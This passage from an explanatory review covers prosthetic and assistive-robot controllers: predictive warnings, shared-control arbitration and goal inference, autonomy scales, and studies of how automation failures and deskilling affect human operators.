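The five participants, all able-bodied, used a thumb joystick to swing the shoulder joint of a robot arm from side to side inside a box 27 cm wide. The arm was light enough to wear, but for this experiment it hung on a mannequin. Each person wore a sleeve with a small vibrating motor over the shoulder and did four five-minute tasks, always in the same order.

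In the first task they could see the arm, and they deliberately pushed it against both walls while the software learned to forecast the load on the motor. For the other three tasks they wore the blindfold, and music hid the sound of the arm hitting the box. They had to approach each wall in turn without touching it. At first they had no feedback. Then the sleeve vibrated whenever the motor load rose above 420 on a scale that ran to 1,024, which happened on contact. In the last task it vibrated when the forecast rose above 900. (The forecast adds up several readings, so it runs to higher numbers than the load itself.)

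The forecast put the least strain on the motor. People using it still brought the arm up to both walls, but the arm touched them lightly and hardly bent. Parker later reported fuller statistics in a 2019 paper that forms part of the thesis. The forecast did significantly better than both no feedback and the contact signal. The contact signal did not do detectably better than no feedback, although Parker and colleagues had described it as an improvement in 2014. With the contact signal, the arm is already straining against the wall by the time a person feels the vibration and reacts.

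Pilarski and colleagues also say the forecast made people move the arm all the way across the box more often. The 2014 paper does not count these crossings. It reports how much time the arm spent at each position, and with the forecast the arm spent more time in the middle and less at the walls. Since the arm moved at a constant speed, it is reasonable to infer that it crossed the box more often.

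The results could have other explanations. The forecast always came last, after people had already practised blindfolded for ten minutes. The walls also never moved, so a vibration at a fixed distance from each wall might have worked just as well. The experiment is therefore better evidence for early warnings than for learned ones. Pilarski and colleagues count this as a case of an adaptive assistant, but the learning was switched off after the first task, so the arm did not adapt during the comparison.

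### Success makes the arm forget

The researchers later gave a practical reason for training the software in advance. An arm that kept learning would have forgotten the walls.

The earlier example shows why. If the near position has reached its full forecast of 800 and the sleeve vibrates at anything above 600, the user feels the warning and turns back. The arm has met no load and none is forecast for the way back, so the software lowers the forecast by a tenth, to 720. After the next two successful approaches, it falls to 648 and then 583. That is below 600, so the sleeve doesn't vibrate on the fourth approach and the arm hits the wall.

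Parker's thesis describes an attempt to solve this with another robot arm, which swung back and forth 50 times per trial, first under automatic control and then with a single human operator. Parker had expected off-policy learning to help, a family of methods that can learn what would happen if the arm behaved differently, for example if it kept going instead of turning back. But the automated arm hit the walls more often with off-policy learning than with the best of the ordinary methods.

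A simpler change worked better. The software read the forecast for a position ahead of the arm instead of its current one. The arm had not yet reached that position, so it had not overwritten the forecast there. When the software looked two positions ahead, the automated arm touched each wall once and then stayed clear. The human moved less regularly and reacted with a delay, and still made a late contact when the software looked four positions ahead. If someone moves the wall, the old forecast also has to fade, or the arm will keep warning about an obstacle that is no longer there.

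In Parker's experiment with the soft cups, the software kept learning while people relied on it. The participants, all able-bodied, controlled the robotic hand with muscle signals and carried the cups across a table 30 times without warnings, then 30 times with them. The warning was a sound that played for the fixed-rule group when the load on the hand's motor passed a threshold, and for the other group when a learned forecast of that load passed the same threshold.

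The fixed rule worked better here, unlike with the blindfolded users, but in both experiments the better signal was the one that arrived in time, whether or not it was learned. In the box, the fixed rule reacted to a collision that was already happening. With the cups, it sounded at half of the hand's load range, and a cup counted as crushed only at three quarters, so there was time to stop squeezing. The learning software started from nothing and gave no signal during the first few crushes.

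People noticed the warning system's early failures but forgave them, and described the warnings as becoming more consistent. Parker had expected the failures to make people distrust the system. Most of their complaints were about controlling the hand with their muscles. In a pilot study in the thesis, one member of the research team played a virtual-reality game in which a handheld controller vibrated to warn of coming gusts of icy wind. Of two learning assistants, the player relied more on the one that became useful sooner, although the other eventually made more accurate predictions. Neither significantly improved the player's score. Early usefulness may therefore matter for trust even if people forgive early mistakes, but this evidence is weak because it comes from a single member of the research team.

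### Training an arm by reward

The arms described so far made predictions, but none had to learn what its user preferred. Pilarski and colleagues had tried this kind of learning in experiments published in 2011 and 2013, in which a controller learned to move several joints of a robot arm at once in response to muscle signals. The controller tried movements, received rewards that were either programmed or given by a person, and gradually improved by repeating well-rewarded movements more often. The person giving the rewards knew exactly how the controller learned, an advantage few patients would have.

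Mathewson and Pilarski (2016) made the situation more realistic by having people steer the arm and reward it at the same time. People doing this have to produce the right muscle signals, watch what the arm does, judge whether it was good, and respond quickly enough to reward the right movement. Pilarski and colleagues (2017) said only that performance might improve and mental load might increase. Mathewson and colleagues (2022) were more definite, writing that such work had led to greater capacity and that research had shown that giving the machine more agency increases the mental demands on the human. They cited the same 2016 experiment for the second claim, so the firmer wording does not reflect new data.

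The experiment also does not test the claim that a person and an arm can achieve more together when the arm is given a goal. An arm that learns from programmed rewards already has a goal. Adding a person's approval changes where the rewards come from and gives the person the extra task of providing them.

### Tool or partner?

Dawson and colleagues ask when a controller stops being a tool. They base their checklist for joint action mainly on a definition by the psychologist Cordula Vesper and colleagues. The definition requires each partner at least to represent its own task and the shared goal, and to keep track of progress. Dawson and colleagues agreed on their marks for the three controllers by discussion, without running an experiment.

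The conventional controller is clearly a tool. Nothing in it changes with experience, so it has nowhere to store a goal or a forecast. Whether pattern recognition and adaptive switching represent the goal depends on how one describes it. If the goal is to make the movement that a certain pattern of muscle activity stands for, a pattern recogniser may represent it, because it is trained to reduce errors at exactly that. If the goal is to pick up a cup, the pattern recogniser has no information about the cup. Adaptive switching does a little better, since it receives the positions of the joints and the load on the gripper and might infer that there is something to grasp. If the goal is to fold a towel, neither controller represents it. Dawson and colleagues conclude that pattern recognition and adaptive switching may be partners in some situations, but that none of the three controllers meets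 the full definition.

They add that a controller trained by an external reward would count as representing a goal, but they did not assess one. By that standard, the arm that Mathewson and Pilarski trained would be closer to partnership than any of the three, and its users may also have had the most to think about.

The checklist is more useful for finding what is missing. Dawson and colleagues note that users cannot tell a pattern recogniser that it has just made a mistake, except by retraining it, and suggest adding a way to do so. They also recommend that arms give users more feedback about both what the controller is doing and the task. Parker's experiment with the cups supports this. The sound gave people information about the cup, but they struggled with their own muscle signals, and Parker suggests that many of them would have gained more from feedback about those signals.

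A prosthetic controller can be useful with little agency of its own. Pattern recognition learns only when its user retrains it, yet people with amputations have used it at home for weeks and mostly preferred it. Adaptive switching comes closer to joint action, but its results come from a robot arm on a desk.

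## How is control divided from moment to moment?

Most learning controllers for prostheses leave the movement itself to the user, but assistive robot arms and wheelchairs often share control of it with planning software. The user may push a joystick to the right just as the software computes a command to go forward. The motors can execute only one command, and the rule that determines which one is called arbitration.

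### Four arrangements

The most cautious arrangement is suggestion with approval, as in adaptive switching. The assistant proposes an action, and nothing moves until the user accepts it. A wrong suggestion therefore does little harm, but the user has to send a signal to accept even a right one.

The two parties can also take turns, with one having full control at any given time. Control may pass at a fixed point in the task or in response to a trigger. *Teleoperation with Intelligent and Customizable Interfaces* (Dragan, Srinivasa and Lee, 2013) mentions a robot that takes over to complete a grasp once it is close enough to the target.

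In delegation, the human gives the assistant a whole subtask. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who positions a robot's hand while the robot controls the hand's orientation or grip force. The user and the robot never compete for control because each controls something different.

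In blending, the human and the assistant both command the same movement at once, and the machine executes a mixture of their commands. *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019) treats taking turns as a special case of blending, in which the assistant's share of the mixture switches between 0% and 100%.

### The blending rule

The usual mixture is a weighted average:

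output = α × assistant's command + (1 − α) × director's command

The director has full control at α = 0, and the assistant does at α = 1. Trautman (2015) notes in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* that wheelchair researchers have widely adopted this rule, and that much of the research on shared control consists of new ways to choose α.

Suppose the user pushes right, which as a command is (1, 0), and the assistant pushes forward, (0, 1).

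| α | Output | Direction | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | (0.75, 0.25) | mostly right, 18° towards forward | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5) | diagonal, 45° | 0.71 |
| 0.75 | (0.25, 0.75) | mostly forward, 72° from right | 0.79 |

The arm slows down even though both parties asked for full speed, and if they pushed in opposite directions at α = 0.5, it would stop. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, avoid this by blending only the direction. The joystick sets the speed until the robot's hand is very close to its goal, and the arm stays still if the user doesn't move the joystick. The user can also change α at any point with a dial.

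When both parties issue the same command, the output is the same at every α. So α measures control authority only when their commands differ, and a user who agrees with the robot may not notice how high α is. Some users in Dragan, Srinivasa and Lee's study kept moving along with a robot that had already taken over, believing they were still in control.

### Inferring the goal from movements

An assistant needs a goal before it can generate its own command to blend with the user's. Asking the user for the goal is often impractical. Song, Du and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robot Trajectron V2* that stating a goal can be difficult or impossible for some people, such as those who control a device through a neural implant. Most systems infer the goal from the user's movements instead.

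Suppose a table has one cup on the left and one on the right. If neither is more likely at the start, the software gives each a probability of 0.5. It classifies every joystick movement as left, straight or right. Because hands are unsteady, people who want the left cup might push left only 60% of the time, straight 30% and right 10%. For the right cup, the left and right figures are swapped. Using Bayes' rule, the software multiplies each goal's probability by the probability of the observed movement given that goal, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

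| Observed movement | Left cup | Right cup |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Straight | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Left | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| Left | 0.97 | 0.03 |

The push straight ahead is equally likely for both cups, so it leaves their probabilities unchanged. The first push left gives 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 for the left cup and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for the right, so the left cup's probability becomes 0.30 / 0.35 = 0.86. The second push left raises it to 0.97.

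Working systems need such probabilities for every possible movement. *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) builds on inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods for inferring people's goals from their actions. Roughly, the approach assumes that people tend to take efficient routes, so a movement that would be a long detour on the way to a cup lowers the probability that the person is reaching for that cup.

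The calculation covers only the goals on the software's list. If the user is reaching left for a spoon that is not on the list, the same three movements still give the left cup a probability of 97%.

Users can make their goal easier to infer by exaggerating their movements. Dragan, Srinivasa and Lee trained four novices to do this with HERB, a two-armed robot that copied their arm movements. During training, the novices saw which of two goals the software predicted and the probability it assigned to that goal. They learned to swing wide towards the side they wanted. On a scale where 0 is an even guess and 1 is full confidence in the right goal, their average score rose from 0.19 to 0.27. Four other people did the same with a simulated robot whose arm had human proportions, and their score rose from 0.21 to 0.42. This is a small example of communicative capital, and how much the pair could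 build depended on whether the arm could reproduce the person's exaggerated movements.

### How confidence sets α

In Dragan and Srinivasa's account, which they call policy blending, the assistant predicts the user's goal, computes the command that would take the robot there (its policy), and blends this command with the user's. The assistant's share, α, should be larger when it is more confident. *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation* first proposed this rule in 2012, and the 2013 article adds that α should also depend on how well the user could manage alone.

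A short conference paper, *Assistive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks*, uses a simple measure of confidence, c = max(0, 1 − d/D), where d is the distance between the user's arm position and the predicted target, and D is the distance at which confidence falls to zero. If D is 40 cm, confidence is 0.25 at 30 cm from the target and 0.75 at 10 cm. A timid assistant increases its share of control, α, as confidence rises, but only up to a ceiling, so the user always keeps some control. An aggressive assistant takes over completely once confidence passes a threshold.

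Eight students tried both the timid and the aggressive assistant with HERB, reaching for the farther of two objects on a table. In half of the tasks, the researchers told the robot which object the student wanted. In the other half, the robot treated the nearer object as the target and kept heading there until the student's arm was closer to the right one. The timid assistant was faster when the robot was wrong. When the robot was right, the aggressive assistant was faster for every student if the object was hard to reach, but made little difference if it was easy to reach.

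Over all tasks, the aggressive assistant was 19 seconds slower, but this average is for a robot that is wrong half the time. Dragan, Srinivasa and Lee estimated that aggressive help would save time overall if the robot was wrong in fewer than 16% of cases. This implies that aggressive help lost about five times as much time on a wrong prediction as it saved on a right one. The exact 16% figure deserves little weight because it comes from eight people who did each task once with each assistant.

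The experiment also exposes a weakness in tying α to confidence, which protects the user only if the assistant is less confident when it is mistaken. Confidence grew with closeness to the predicted object, so the robot could become more confident while it was wrong. It would not be less confident in the case of the unlisted spoon.

### Helping before the goal is clear

Policy blending also gives little help early on. Suppose two cups are on the far side of the table and the person is equally likely to want either one. An assistant that waits until it is confident does nothing, even though moving forward would help in both cases.

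Javdani and colleagues (2018) proposed an alternative that doesn't require settling on one goal. For each action the robot could take, their method estimates how much effort would remain for each possible goal, averages these estimates weighted by the probability of each goal, and picks the action with the lowest average.

Suppose the hand is at the edge of the table and the cups are 40 cm ahead, one 10 cm to the left and the other 10 cm to the right. Each cup is then 41.2 cm away. If the robot moves the hand 10 cm straight ahead, 31.6 cm remain to either cup. If it moves the hand 10 cm toward the left cup, 31.2 cm remain to that cup and 32.7 cm to the other, an average of 32.0 cm when both are equally likely. Going straight is therefore best in that case, and it brings the hand nearly 10 cm closer to whichever cup the user wants. If the left cup has a probability of 0.97, heading left is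 better, with an average of 31.3 cm remaining.

The method is called hindsight optimization because each estimate assumes the robot will know the goal from the next step on. An exact solution would also consider what the robot could learn by waiting or by making a move that helps reveal the goal, but that calculation is usually too large. In experiments by Javdani and colleagues, people reached their goals faster and with less input than when the robot had to predict one goal before helping.

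In a blend, pushing harder to the right immediately moves the output to the right, in proportion to 1 − α. With hindsight optimization, the push serves partly as evidence of the user's goal, and it may not change the robot's action until it has changed the probabilities. A designer can add a penalty for departing from the user's command, but then has to decide how large to make it, which is much the same problem as choosing α.

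### Left plus right makes straight ahead

Suppose a wheelchair is heading towards a pillar. The user steers right to avoid it, with the command (0.6, 0.8), while the assistant steers left, with (−0.6, 0.8). Either route is safe, but blending the commands equally (α = 0.5) cancels their sideways parts and gives (0, 0.8), which sends the wheelchair straight into the pillar.

Trautman showed that no fixed weight solves this properly. Near-equal weights cause the collision, a high α overrides a user who has made a safe choice, and a low α leaves the user without help. He also proved that averaging is the best solution if the user's intention and the assistant's plan each have a single peak, meaning one preferred route with small variations around it. Then α = γ/(γ + σ), where σ is the uncertainty in the assistant's plan and γ is how far the assistant may stray from the user's command. Averaging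 is generally not the best solution when there are several good routes.

Trautman's alternative keeps every safe route in the calculation and multiplies the assistant's rating of each by how well it agrees with the user's steering. Say the assistant rates the left route 0.6 and the right one 0.4, and the user's steering gives the left an agreement score of 0.05 and the right 0.9. The products are 0.03 and 0.36, so the wheelchair goes right. The assistant gives up the route it rated higher because the other is nearly as good and the user evidently wants it. Trautman based his case for this method on probability theory and ran no experiments.

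*Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies* (Oh, Toussaint and Mainprice, 2021) keeps blending but trains the rule for α. The software detects decision points, where the robot has several distinct options, such as two ways around an obstacle, and gives the human more authority there. This is sensible, but a user with a noisy interface gets the least help when a steering error matters most.

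Another remedy lowers α as the two commands diverge, for instance by setting it to the cosine of the angle between them. The commands around the pillar are 74° apart, which gives an α of 0.28 and an output of (0.26, 0.8). The chair now turns right, but at 18° instead of the 37° the user asked for, and it may still clip the pillar. Hindsight optimization avoids averaging the commands. Driving into the pillar is costly whichever goal the user has, so that action never ranks best.

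### A change of mind looks like noise

The user who has pushed left twice now decides to take the right cup and pushes right. The software can't distinguish this push from a twitch. By the same Bayesian calculation, the probability of the left cup falls only from 0.97 to 0.86, so the robot keeps helping the user towards the left cup. A second push right lowers that probability to 0.50, and a third makes the right cup more likely. After ten pushes to the left, the user would need eleven to the right to make the right cup more likely.

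The estimate changes this slowly because the calculation assumes that the user's goal stays the same. A designer can instead allow for, say, a 10% chance that the goal changes before each movement. Then the probability of the left cup never rises above 0.98, and however long the user has been heading left, one push right lowers it to 0.56 and a second to 0.17. But a single twitch is then enough to make the estimate almost completely uncertain, and the robot withdraws most of its help. People with tremor or a poor muscle signal need the slower version most, but they also find it the most tiring to overrule.

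Song and colleagues address both failures together. They criticise the common fix of handing control back when the disagreement passes a threshold, because a large deviation may not be deliberate. Their software combines a prediction of what this user tends to do in such a place with a model of how noisy the interface is, so it gives the same sudden command more weight from a reliable joystick than from an erratic implant. For the pillar problem, it predicts several possible routes and matches the user's command to the one it fits best. A final step rules out movements that would cause a collision.

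In tests with people using a keyboard and monkeys with neural implants, the system inferred intent better than earlier methods and navigated safely and efficiently. It still has to learn a user's habits from past behaviour, which is least useful when the user does something new. No model can classify a single ambiguous push with certainty, but users know whether they pushed deliberately and would be more likely to correct the robot promptly if they could see its guess.

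### Showing the inferred goal

That guess is hard to read from the robot's movement. In the experiment with timid and aggressive help, users said that they could not tell from HERB's motion whether it had guessed right, and that they stopped trusting the aggressive version once they had seen it go wrong.

In *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026) tested whether it helps to tell people what a robot has inferred about their goal. Their 25 participants shelved groceries and sorted recycling by steering a robot arm with a game controller. The robot used their input and a camera image to infer which object they wanted. In some trials it gave no sign of its inference. In others, a tablet drew a box around the inferred object or a voice named it. A fuller version of each also gave the robot's confidence in the alternatives. The inference and the blending rule stayed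 the same, so any difference between trials had to come from how people steered.

All four displays increased how much of the time the inferred goal was correct and made the inference switch between objects less often. The fuller versions did no better than the simple ones on either measure. Participants' preferences depended on the task. For the shelves, 52% liked the full visual display best. For the more cluttered recycling task, only 16% did, while 48% chose the single box. Very few participants wanted to hear a list of percentages while steering.

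The experiment gave people their targets in advance, so it shows that a display helps them correct a wrong inference, but not how it would work when they change their minds halfway. Belsare and colleagues recruited participants on a university campus and left tests with people who have motor impairments to future work. Someone limited to two muscle signals could see the wrong box as clearly as anyone else, but would have fewer ways to respond.

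### Why a scale of authority does not measure agency

Human-factors researchers usually describe these arrangements as points on a scale. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) created the best-known scale, which has ten levels, in a report on remotely operated undersea machines. At the bottom, the human does everything. Further up, the computer lists options, suggests one, carries out its suggestion if the human approves, acts unless the human vetoes it within a limited time, or acts first and reports afterwards. At the top, the computer decides everything and ignores the human.

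Suggestion with approval corresponds exactly to level five on this scale. Delegation needs two levels at once, because an assistant may have complete control of grip force and none over where the hand goes. Blending has no obvious level, because at α = 0.5 both parties act continuously and nobody proposes, approves or vetoes anything.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) made the scale less crude by rating four functions separately: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Beer and colleagues (2014) likewise asked how a human and a robot divide sensing, planning and acting, though they still arranged the results in ten levels from manual control to full autonomy. In the system that Belsare and colleagues tested, the software locates the objects and infers the goal, the user decides what the goal is, and both move the arm. A profile like this says much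 more than a single number. (Other researchers have since made ladders for software agents, and for how far a machine may disobey.)

All these scales record who does what, but not whether the assistant adapts, has a goal or models its user, so they don't measure agency. The dial that Collier and colleagues gave their users changes the assistant's authority over direction from none to all of it without changing its agency. At α = 0 the arm follows the joystick, and at α = 1 it takes the shortest path to the object, with the user controlling little more than the speed. The software computes the same path to the same goal at every setting. Collier and colleagues rate the system low on running without human involvement and high on pursuing a goal.

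Authority and agency tend to rise together in open-ended work. A robot that clears a table unaided needs some representation of a cleared table, but the wheelchair's automatic brake needs no goal, because stopping works for almost any obstacle. A high level on one of these scales is therefore weak evidence of agency, and the evidence is weaker for narrower tasks.

Two assistants can also have equal authority but differ in agency. One robot arm might follow a fixed rule that pulls the hand towards the nearest object, at α = 0.5. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Zhu and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot that models its user as someone who adapts, and tries to guide them towards a more effective strategy, sometimes against their own preference, while keeping their trust. If that robot also ran at α = 0.5, it would have the same authority score as the fixed arm.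 But the fixed arm's user would have to overcome a constant pull, while the adaptive robot's user might come to prefer the robot's strategy.

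## Does more autonomy make the partnership more robust?

How much authority an assistant should have depends partly on whether the user or the assistant is more likely to go wrong. An assistant with more authority can correct a poor signal from the user, but its own mistakes also go further before the user can stop them. People who build assistive devices have mostly tested how well an assistant makes up for poor signals, by comparing users with and without a working assistant. Most of the evidence on what happens when the assistant is mistaken comes from human-factors research on pilots, drivers and power station crews, or on students doing simplified versions of those jobs.

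### When the director's signal is poor

Brain-computer interfaces worn on the head provide some of the poorest signals. They record the electroencephalogram (EEG), the faint electrical activity that reaches the scalp, and decode it into commands for a cursor or a robot. Edelman, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* that passing through the skull makes the signal noisy and limits how much information a user can send per second. Electrodes inside the brain provide a better signal, but they require surgery, and so far only people in clinical trials have them.

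In a 2025 study in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Johannes Lee, Jonathan Kao and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to make up for the poor signal with an AI "copilot". One program decoded movements from the EEG. The copilot used those movements and a camera to infer what the person was trying to do, and helped the cursor or robot arm do it.

*AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025), a statement from UCLA's Samueli School of Engineering, describes four participants: three without motor impairments and one paralysed from the waist down. They steered a cursor to eight targets, holding it on each for at least half a second, and used a robot arm to move four blocks to set positions on a table. All four were significantly faster with the AI copilot. The paralysed man could not finish the block task without it, and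 with it he took about six and a half minutes. His cursor control was almost four times better with the copilot, according to the bioengineer Eduardo Fernández in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025).

Fernández also explains why a copilot can help so much. Once the goal of a movement is clear, the rest is fairly predictable, so software can fill it in. Choosing one of four blocks takes only two bits, whereas steering a gripper to a block takes a continuous stream of corrections. A signal too noisy to steer the gripper may therefore still be good enough to choose a block.

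The same reasoning suggests the benefit would shrink on a cluttered table, where there are more goals to tell apart. Fernández notes that the tasks did not simulate daily life and that the study had only one patient. That patient was also paralysed in his legs, and people who cannot use their arms need a robot arm more than he did.

A bionic hand developed at the University of Utah addresses a milder problem. Its users can clearly signal that they want to close the hand, but they struggle to control how far and how hard it closes. Marshall Trout, Jacob George and colleagues fitted a commercial hand with new fingertips, each containing a pressure sensor and an infrared sensor that detects objects up to a few centimetres away. According to the University of Utah's *U engineers give a bionic hand a mind of its own*, the fingers could detect a cotton ball dropped on them.

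A neural network uses these readings to predict the position each finger must reach to touch the object. The hand continuously blends that prediction with the user's muscle signals. The machine shapes the fingers around the object and stops them on contact, while the user controls the timing and firmness of the grasp (Petrova, 2025, *New AI system reduces the mental effort of using bionic hands*).

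Nine people with intact limbs and four with amputations below the elbow tried the hand. They had to move an object that counted as broken if they squeezed it too hard. With shared control, they broke it much less often, and they also dropped a large ball less often. Nature Asia's *Robotics* (2025), the publisher's summary, reports that users controlled their grip more precisely with shared control than when either the human or the machine had sole control.

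The most striking result is how much assistance helped participants handle disposable cups, though accounts of it differ. Trout told Michigan Public (2025) that without assistance the participants crushed or dropped the cup every time. Petrova describes one man with an amputation who failed almost every attempt without assistance and succeeded in most with it. *Scientists built an AI co-pilot for prosthetic bionic hands* gives one or two successes in ten without the AI and eight or nine with it, for fragile objects in general. All three accounts describe a large effect, but its exact size would be uncertain even if they matched, because there were four prosthesis users.

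Participants also had to press a button whenever they felt a small vibration on their collarbone or hip. They responded faster with shared control, which suggests that grasping took less of their attention. For someone who wants to talk over coffee, this may matter as much as not breaking the cup. But all the tests took place in a laboratory, and Petrova notes that bright sunlight or dirt might interfere with the sensors. If that happened, a user who had stopped paying attention to the grasp would be less likely to notice.

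### A reflex that is faster than its user

Some errors happen too fast for any user to correct. A prosthesis can vibrate against its user's skin when it senses a cup slipping, but Matos, Capsi-Morales and Piazza (2025), in *Autonomous slip control inspired by human physiology for improved shared control strategy*, estimate that correcting the grip this way takes about a second. A cup that falls freely from a table hits the floor in less than half that time. Their slip detector took about 16 milliseconds, and a deliberate delay for measuring friction brought the lag to about 25 milliseconds, during which a freely falling cup drops 3 mm.

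Their controller combines two ways of detecting a slip. It first looks for the rapid vibrations an object makes as it slides across the fingers, and tightens the grip when it finds them. After a full second without a slip, it treats the grasp as stable and records the ratio of the force along the fingers' surface (shear) to the force pressing into the object. It then tries to keep that ratio constant.

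Suppose a cup pulls down with 3 newtons while the hand presses with 7.5, a ratio of 0.4 (these figures are invented). Someone pours in water, and the pull rises to 4 newtons. The ratio is now 0.53, so the hand tightens until it presses with 10 newtons and the ratio is back at 0.4. The controller needs no data on the cup's weight or material, because it derives a safe ratio from the first moments of the grasp.

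Matos and colleagues compared the combined controller with friction control alone, vibration control alone and no slip control in bench tests. In each of 260 trials, a robotic hand held one of five plastic objects while a robot arm struck the object from above three times to make it slip. The objects jerked less with the combined controller than with friction control alone or no control, and the hand squeezed less hard than with vibration control alone. In a separate test, the hand lifted a cylinder tied to a half-kilogram weight. It dropped the cylinder with no control and with friction control alone, but held on with vibration control alone and with the combined controller. They ran this test only once per controller.

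The controller also wrongly classified vibrations from the moving hand and robot arm as slips, which made it squeeze harder than necessary at the start of a grasp. The extra force is harmless on a plastic cylinder but might crush a foam cup, and a user who reacts too slowly to stop a slip can't prevent that either.

By design, the reflex acts only while the user's muscles are quiet, and any deliberate muscle signal suspends it. The bench tests used direct commands instead of muscle signals, so they show that the reflex can catch an object but not how well a person could overrule it.

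### When the assistant fails

Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic argument about automation failure in a 1983 article, *Ironies of Automation*, which dealt mainly with industrial plants. Designers automate a job because they regard human operators as unreliable, but they leave those operators the tasks that could not be automated, including taking over when the automation fails. Taking over is the hardest part of the work, and automation makes people worse at it.

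The decline starts when people stop practicing. People who control a process by hand constantly make small corrections, so they know how it responds, but they lose this knowledge when they only monitor it. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators would not have those skills.

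Better automation also makes it harder for people to stay attentive, because it leaves them less to see. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens.

An operator who has stopped watching has poorer situation awareness, the human-factors term for knowing what is going on, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Operators build up this awareness by making decisions, so they cannot recover it by glancing at the dials. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Operators who have to take over when automation suddenly fails do not have that time.

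The operator therefore takes over late and has to work out what is wrong while trying to fix it. The problem is also likely to be unusual, since the automation would have handled an ordinary one.

Research on driving supports parts of this chain. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review, found that automation made drivers less aware of the situation when they turned their freed attention to other tasks, but could make them more aware if they had a reason to watch the road. In *Under pressure*, a driving simulator study from 2023, drivers steered less steadily when they took over from an automated car that had failed, though all but one of those who took over kept safe control of their speed and distance.

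The argument only partly fits a bionic hand. The user starts every grasp and is usually watching the object, so a failure is obvious at once and generally does no more harm than a dropped cup. Loss of practice is more of a concern. Someone who has relied for a year on fingers that stop by themselves has had little reason to judge grip force, but would have to if a sensor failed.

### The lumberjack effect

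In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues tested the argument by combining 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation on the same task. They counted a system as more automated if it did more of the work at one stage, or if it also took on a later stage. A medical system that recommends a treatment, for example, is more automated than one that only makes a diagnosis.

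The experiments had measured performance in different ways, so the researchers ranked the systems within each experiment, once by degree of automation and once by how well people performed with them. They then calculated how closely the two rankings agreed, on a scale from −1 (exactly opposite) to +1 (identical).

More automation was associated with better performance while the automation worked (+0.51), but with worse performance when it failed and people had to do the task by hand (−0.34). It was also associated with a lower workload and poorer situation awareness. Wickens and others call this pattern the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher a tree is, the harder it falls.

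Most of the harm appeared when systems went from only gathering and interpreting information to also choosing the action. In the six experiments that compared these two kinds of system, the agreement between autonomy and performance was +0.68 in routine operation and −0.90 after a breakdown. The researchers suggest that choosing the action themselves keeps people aware of the situation.

These figures measure how consistently more automation went with worse recovery, but not how much worse the recovery was. A recovery two seconds slower would count the same as one two minutes slower if both differences were statistically significant. Only nine of the 18 experiments measured how well people worked by hand after a breakdown, and most used students. The analysis of the boundary came after the main results and rests on very few experiments, so −0.90 is a reason to investigate further rather than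 a reliable estimate.

Researchers dispute whether trained professionals show the same pattern. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) studied licensed nuclear operating crews in a full-scale control room simulator. The crews carried out realistic procedures by hand or with different degrees of computer support. Their situation awareness increased with automation, and they handled failures no worse. Jamieson and Skraaning had already argued that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and that laboratory tasks are therefore a poor basis for predicting what happens in a control room.

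Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the simulator experiment had not properly tested the lumberjack effect. A valve in the plant failed to close, but the computer support kept working and, unsurprisingly, helped the crew deal with the fault. To test the lumberjack effect, the support itself would have to disappear or recommend wrong steps.

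They also objected that the study did not measure routine performance, so it could not have shown a trade-off. It had only eight crews in each condition. Its measure of situation awareness tested whether operators knew which readings were important, rather than what the readings currently were. As automation increased, the crews did report more of the problems that the lumberjack effect predicts when asked about them directly.

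The objection about the valve is the most damaging, and it also limits other encouraging results. *Impact of Automation* (Balfe et al.) compared three levels of automation in simulated railway signalling. With more automation, people reported a lower workload even during disruption, and their performance was most consistent at the highest level. But disruption on the railway is different from a fault in the automation.

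Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, made the automation itself fail. Participants directed simulated air traffic with software that helped them detect aircraft on conflicting paths but sometimes left a conflict unresolved. Participants with less automation were faster to resolve the conflicts it missed. This supports the lumberjack effect for the kind of failure it was meant to describe, but doesn't settle how experienced crews would respond in a real control room, which Wickens and colleagues accept is an open question.

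The two camps' results are compatible because automation can help people cope with trouble elsewhere while it works, but leave them worse off when it breaks. For example, a prosthetic hand with a slip reflex would perform better than one without it if someone knocked the user's elbow, but worse if the reflex misfired.

### Colonoscopy without the AI

An experiment that lasts an afternoon can show inattention but is hardly long enough to show the loss of a skill. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues followed 19 experienced doctors for longer. The doctors performed colonoscopies at four Polish centres, looking for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer.

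At the end of 2021, the centres introduced AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen during the examination. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor had the AI. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations before (226 of 795) and 22.4% afterwards (145 of 648). The drop of six percentage points was statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5 points. It is also larger than one would expect from the distinction between giving information and taking action, because this AI only points things out on the screen and the doctor still decides what to do.

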